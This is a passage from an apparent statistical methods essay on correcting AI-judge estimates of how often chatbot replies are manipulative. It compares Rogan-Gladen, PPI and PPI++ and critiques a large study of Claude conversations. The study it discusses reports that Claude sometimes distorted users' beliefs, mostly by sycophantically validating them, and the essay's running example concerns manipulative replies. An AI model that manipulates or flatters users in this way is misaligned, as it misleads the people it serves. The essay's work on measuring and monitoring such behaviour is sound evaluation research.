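Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing human labels between manipulative and harmless replies. For this judge, it recommends labelling about eight harmless replies for every manipulative one. The rule uses the share of replies the judge flags as an estimate of prevalence, which is inaccurate here. Using the true prevalence of 1% gives a ratio of about 54 to one, but the interval would be only slightly narrower, because under either ratio most of the labels go to harmless replies, which are used to measure specificity.

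The variance formula understates the uncertainty when the judge makes no false flags in the validation sample. The measured specificity is then 100%, so the middle term becomes zero, as if the agency knew the specificity exactly. If the true false-flag rate is r, the probability of seeing no false flags in m harmless replies is (1 − r)ᵐ. This probability is at least 5% for values of r up to about 3/m, which gives a more realistic upper limit on the false-flag rate. No false flags in 200 harmless replies is therefore compatible with a false-flag rate of 1.5%, which is higher than the prevalence the agency is trying to measure.

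### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), corrects the flagged share without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Suppose people label a random sample of 1,000 of the agency's 10,000 replies. They find 10 manipulative replies (1.0%), while the judge flags 57 of the same 1,000 (5.7%). The judge's figure is 4.7 percentage points too high in this sample. If the judge flags 5.75% of the other 9,000 replies, PPI subtracts 4.7 points and estimates a prevalence of 1.05%.

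The average PPI estimate over many random samples equals the share of responses that people would label manipulative, however poor the judge is. But a single estimate can be imprecise. Here its 95% margin of error is about 1.5 points, compared with 0.6 points for simply reporting the 1.0% that people found. PPI does worse because the judge's many false flags vary from sample to sample and add noise.

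A later version, PPI++, addresses this by giving the judge a weight:

estimate = human share + weight × (judge's share in the unlabelled replies − judge's share in the labelled replies)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight for this judge is about 0.12, which brings the margin down to 0.59 points, compared with 0.62 for human labels alone. The judge's 9,000 extra labels therefore improve precision by about 5%.

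Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these methods mathematically in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They assume that the human-labelled items are a random sample and that the judge's labels are yes or no. Under these assumptions, and with large samples, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be. Ordinary PPI is less precise, and Rogan-Gladen is less precise still unless the judge is perfect.

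The differences can be large. Chen and colleagues also used Chatbot Arena votes to estimate Claude Opus 4's win rate against each of three other models. They had people's choices for about 10% of the comparisons, and automatic labels from two quite weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. The Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, while the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

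However, Chen and colleagues left out the simplest alternative, averaging the human labels and ignoring the judge. The 41 to 49 human votes in each comparison would have given intervals about as narrow as those from PPI++. Their simulations also cover only prevalences from 10% to 90%, so they don't show how well the intervals work for a behaviour found in 1% of replies.

### When the validation sample differs from the target

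Unlike PPI, Rogan-Gladen can work when manipulation is more common in the validation sample than in the replies the agency wants to count, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, prevalence was 50% in the target and between 25% and 75% in the validation sample, and only the Rogan-Gladen estimate remained unbiased throughout.

This table shows what each method would give on average for the agency's judge when the true prevalence in the target is 1%:

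| Validation sample | Rogan-Gladen | PPI |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of the target | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% manipulative, with the same error rates | 1.0% | 3.25% |
| 1% manipulative, but specificity is 0.95 there and 0.93 in the target | 3.6% | 3.0% |

PPI fails in the second row because the judge's excess depends on prevalence. In a sample where 10% of replies are manipulative, the judge flags 12.5%, an excess of only 2.5 points. Subtracting that from 5.75% leaves an estimate of 3.25%. The agency could avoid this problem by weighting each labelled reply by its known probability of selection. This is a natural extension of the method Chen and colleagues describe, though they leave the wider problem of differences between validation and target samples to future work.

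The problem in the third row is harder to fix, because neither method can detect that the judge makes more mistakes in the target. If the agency knows the likely cause, it can sometimes correct for it. Lee and colleagues suggest grouping responses by a factor such as length, measuring the judge's errors in each group and correcting each group separately. But this works only for causes that someone has thought of. Drawing the validation sample at random from the responses the agency wants to count also protects against unknown causes.

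### Reusing one validation for several apps

If an agency comparing many apps measures its judge's error rates once and uses them for every app, its prevalence estimates can be badly wrong, as Fiedler shows. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's J, so a mismatch in error rates distorts the estimate more when J is smaller.

In the earlier example of a plain app and a theatrical one, 1% of each app's replies were manipulative, but the judge flagged 5.75% of the plain app's replies and 10.7% of the theatrical app's. If the agency corrects both figures with the error rates from the plain app, the estimates are 1.0% and 7.6%. The correction widens the false difference from about 5 points to 6.6, and the theatrical app's rate now appears to be more than seven times the plain app's instead of nearly twice.

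Fiedler found the same problem when comparing Gemma and Qwen on biology questions. Gemma was more accurate, but two judges' uncorrected scores put it behind Qwen by 12.7 and 11.5 points. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened these false gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with intervals that excluded zero. For one judge, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

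Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoided the confident wrong answer, but made the Rogan-Gladen intervals too wide to be useful. One ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of the true 4.8, and most of its intervals excluded the true difference. Reusing another model's labels with PPI++ doesn't help, because removing the bias then turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen formula.

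Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, as well as the difference in J between the models being compared. A large difference is a good reason not to correct both models with the same error rates, but a small one doesn't prove that doing so is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges. The two models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other.

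### How many human labels each design needs

Suppose the agency wants to estimate a prevalence of about 1% to within 0.5 percentage points, and the judge has already labelled enough replies to make the sampling error in the flagged share negligible.

With the Rogan-Gladen estimator, estimating prevalence to within 0.5 percentage points requires estimating specificity to within 0.5 × 0.75/0.99, or 0.379 percentage points. That takes 0.95 × 0.05 × (1.96/0.00379)², or about 12,700, harmless replies. Allowing for uncertainty in the sensitivity raises the number to about 13,000.

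For **random human labels** with no judge at all, the number is 0.01 × 0.99 × (1.96/0.005)², or about 1,520.

The agency can also **split the human labels** between replies that the judge flagged and replies that it didn't. This works like the earlier enriched sample, with the judge's label in place of a phrase search. The best split depends on each group's size and its standard deviation, which is √[share manipulative × (1 − share manipulative)]:

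| Group | Share of all replies | Share manipulative | Standard deviation | Size × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5.75% | 13.9% | 0.346 | 0.0199 |
| Unflagged | 94.25% | 0.21% | 0.046 | 0.0434 |

The last column adds up to 0.0633, so the number of labels needed is 0.0633² × (1.96/0.005)², or about 615. Dividing them in proportion to the last column gives 193 flagged replies and 422 unflagged ones.

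The same calculations for PPI and PPI++ complete the comparison:

| Design | Human labels for ±0.5 points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | About 13,000 harmless replies |
| PPI | About 7,600 random replies |
| Human labels alone | About 1,520 random replies |
| PPI++ | About 1,365 random replies |
| Split between flagged and unflagged | About 615 replies, in theory |

Rogan-Gladen is a poor choice here if the agency has to collect the labels from scratch, because people could label 13,000 random replies and estimate the prevalence directly to within about 0.2 percentage points. The method makes more sense when the agency can reuse existing labels and has good reason to think the error rates still apply.

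Lee and colleagues work out when a Rogan-Gladen estimate is more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels on randomly chosen items. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half of the items are positive and, by their formula, about 99% when 1% are positive. According to their conference poster, none of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

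The calculation behind the 615 labels in the last design is too optimistic. The sample of 422 unflagged replies would contain, on average, 0.9 manipulative ones that the judge missed, and there is a 41% chance that it would contain none. In that case, the agency would estimate a prevalence of about 0.8%, and the standard formula would give a margin of only 0.3 points, because the margin is calculated as if zero missed cases in the sample meant zero among all the unflagged replies. By the 3/m rule, up to 0.7% of the unflagged replies could still be manipulative, so the true prevalence could be as high as about 1.5%.

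With one missed case in the sample, the estimate would be about 1.0%, and with two it would be about 1.25%. A normal approximation does not describe such jumps well, so the agency should use an interval designed for small counts and label more unflagged replies than the formula recommends. With 200 flagged replies and 1,300 unflagged ones, the theoretical margin is about 0.36 points. If people found no missed cases, the unflagged replies could add at most about 0.2 points to the prevalence. This design uses slightly fewer labels than a purely random sample and gives a more precise estimate.

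The split also depends on error rates that the agency won't know in advance, so the agency needs to run a pilot. A bad guess at those rates makes the prevalence estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people label a random sample from each group.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI judges on a much larger scale. They looked for "disempowerment potential" in 1,499,397 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. This category includes conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users hand moral judgements or personal decisions to the AI. It is broader than manipulation, but it overlaps with sycophancy. When Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, it most often did so by validating what they already thought.

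Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. The most common severe form of disempowerment potential was "reality distortion", in 0.076% of all conversations. The other two severe forms were rarer, so the paper reports that severe forms occur in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

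A 95% interval for the 0.076% runs from about 0.072% to 0.080%, but it leaves out any mistakes by the two models.

Appendix B describes a test of Opus on 50 English conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The sample was spread across the predicted severity levels and included extra conversations that an initial classifier had called severe. One person rated each conversation on all seven scales, which produced 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating as the person in 260 cases (74.29%) and was within one level in 337 (96.29%).

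This is reasonable evidence that Opus's severity ratings broadly resemble one person's. It doesn't show that the 0.076% is accurate, for several reasons.

A difference of one level matters when the claim is about severe cases. If Opus called every moderate conversation severe, those ratings would all still count as within one level. A judge that answered "mild" every time would be within one level on everything except the severe cases. To correct the headline rate, readers would need to know how often Opus and the human rater each used "severe" on the reality-distortion scale and how often they agreed on it. The appendix reports agreement for each scale, but not these counts.

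The sample of 50 validation conversations is also too small to measure a low false-positive rate. Opus gave a severe rating for reality distortion to about 1,140 of the 110,233 screened conversations, or roughly 1%. If it wrongly rated 1% of the screened conversations as severe, false positives could account for the whole figure. Even if Opus had made no such mistakes in the validation sample, its false-positive rate could have been as high as 6%. Ruling out a rate of 1% would take around 300 screened conversations with no false positives.

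Missed cases could make the true rate higher than the estimate. On a separate set of 5,000 conversations, the screener removed 11.7% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for disempowerment potential, though it removed a smaller share of the more serious cases. If there were no false positives and the two models together missed more than 24% of cases of severe reality distortion, its true rate would exceed one in a thousand. An exact match rate of 74% across all levels doesn't rule out a miss rate that high.

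The test had only one human rater, so it can't show whether another person would have used the same threshold. The conversations in the test may also have been unusual, because users chose to submit feedback on them. The screener removed 78% of conversations in the feedback data but 93% in the main sample, which suggests that the two sets differed considerably.

Some of these gaps come from the study's privacy rules. Automated systems processed the main sample, and nobody reviewed the raw conversations, so the researchers couldn't label a random sample by hand, as PPI and the split design both require. They could correct the rate only with error rates from other conversations, and they couldn't check whether those error rates applied to the main sample. The restriction was sensible because some users were discussing abuse or suicidal thoughts.

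The privacy rules allowed the researchers to use more feedback conversations, have several people rate each one, and publish the counts for each severity level. They could also ask a random sample of users for permission to read a conversation. Users who agreed might differ from those who refused, but their conversations would probably resemble the main sample more closely than the feedback data do.

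Sharma and colleagues say their results are not high-precision estimates or a definitive measure of disempowerment. The study provides good evidence that the patterns they describe occur in real use, and that Opus rarely rates cases as severe. A careful version of the headline would be "Claude Opus 4.5 rated 0.076% of conversations as having severe potential to distort users' beliefs, after another model had screened out 93%."

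Opus found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. Sharma and colleagues are less cautious about this figure. They call their estimates for such outcomes a likely lower bound because users may never report what happened. But a count is a lower bound only if it contains few false positives, and they checked this classifier on only a few positive examples.

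### When the reference labels are wrong

All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct. If the labellers make mistakes, the corrected figure is an estimate of the prevalence they would report, not of the true prevalence.

Suppose the agency's human raters catch 90% of manipulative replies and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If 1% of replies are manipulative, the raters correctly flag 0.9% of all replies and wrongly flag another 0.99%. Although these raters are excellent, their labels give a prevalence of 1.89%, nearly twice the true figure. With a validation sample drawn at random from the target, Rogan-Gladen, PPI, PPI++ and the split design would also estimate about 1.89%.

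The human errors also make the judge look worse than it is. If people and the judge make their mistakes independently, the judge's measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 41%, because more than half of the replies that people label manipulative are harmless. A reader might then try to improve the judge when the human labels are the larger problem.

An enriched validation sample can make the error much worse. Suppose half of the validation replies are manipulative and people mislabel 10% of those as harmless. When the judge correctly flags one of these mislabelled replies, it is counted as a false positive, so the judge's measured specificity falls from 95% to 88%. Applying Rogan-Gladen to the 5.75% of live replies that the judge flagged then gives a prevalence estimate of −9.1%. The method therefore needs nearly perfect reference labels to correct for differences in prevalence.

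The split design is also sensitive to human labelling errors among the 422 unflagged replies. Each one that raters label manipulative adds about 0.22 percentage points to the estimate. If they wrongly label 1% of harmless replies as manipulative, they will make about four such mistakes in this group and raise the estimate by nearly a full point. A second person, without seeing the first person's labels, should check the replies labelled manipulative and a random sample of those labelled harmless. Checking only the positive labels would remove false positives but leave missed cases.

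A majority vote among three raters with the same accuracy would nearly solve the problem if their mistakes were independent. The vote would correctly flag about 97% of manipulative replies and wrongly flag only 0.03% of harmless ones, giving an estimated prevalence of almost exactly 1%.

Mistakes that raters share with the judge are even harder to detect. If 30% of guilt appeals are made as jokes, and both the raters and the judge miss all of them, their labels will agree on those replies. The judge's measured sensitivity will be too high, and every corrected estimate will leave out that 30%.

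When competent raters disagree because they have different standards, statistical correction cannot establish which standard is right. The agency can recalculate the whole estimate, including the judge's error rates, under a strict standard and a lenient one to show how much the choice matters. If the corrected prevalence is 0.6% under one and 2.5% under the other, that range belongs next to the headline figure, because a confidence interval around either number would not account for the choice of standard.
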